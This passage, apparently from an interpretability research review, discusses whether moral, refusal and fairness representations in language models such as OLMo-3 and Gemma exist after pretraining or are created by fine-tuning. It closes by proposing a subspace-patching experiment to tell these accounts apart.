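For broad moral content, the evidence favours a connection between the representations in pretrained and tuned models. Besides the framing result in Gemma, Yu and colleagues found directions for moral foundations in all seven of their pretrained models, and Liga and colleagues found latents that responded to the word "morally" in both pretrained and tuned models. Reblitz-Richardson tracked a three-dimensional moral subspace in OLMo-3 through training. The subspace's cosine similarity to its final pretrained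 form rose from 0.869 after 1,000 steps to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later stages barely moved it.

A related probe in the same study had perfect accuracy at every checkpoint, which suggests that the moral and neutral texts were easy to tell apart, perhaps by vocabulary. So the early appearance of this subspace doesn't show that the model could distinguish fair from unfair treatment after 1,000 steps.

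Refusal looks more like something that tuning creates. The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests before tuning had a cosine of only 0.155 with the refusal direction after tuning. That is above the study's chance threshold of 0.070, so tuning may have built on a weak starting point. The court-case study also points towards creation by tuning, but it is small, and its negative results for pretrained models could easily be false negatives.

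Steering OLMo-3-32B along the value direction reportedly made its text kinder, even though the model had no instruction tuning. This complicates the connection account because, if the result holds up, some connection between values and output must exist before tuning. It wouldn't contradict the Gemma study, because writing a kinder continuation and answering "Yes" to a moral question are different outputs, and tuning may mostly affect the second.

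The question is still open for fairness and privacy. To test it directly for fairness, researchers could learn a fairness subspace from the pretrained model and give that model a few solved examples so that it can answer "fair" or "unfair". They could then patch the same subspace between the test-score and surname stories in both the pretrained and tuned models. If the patch worked equally well in both, tuning would have neither created the feature nor connected it to the model's answers. If it worked only in the tuned model, and the pretrained model could still answer simple factual questions about the stories, that would be good evidence that tuning had made the connection. If it failed in both but a subspace learned from the tuned model worked there, tuning would probably have created a new feature or moved the old one.
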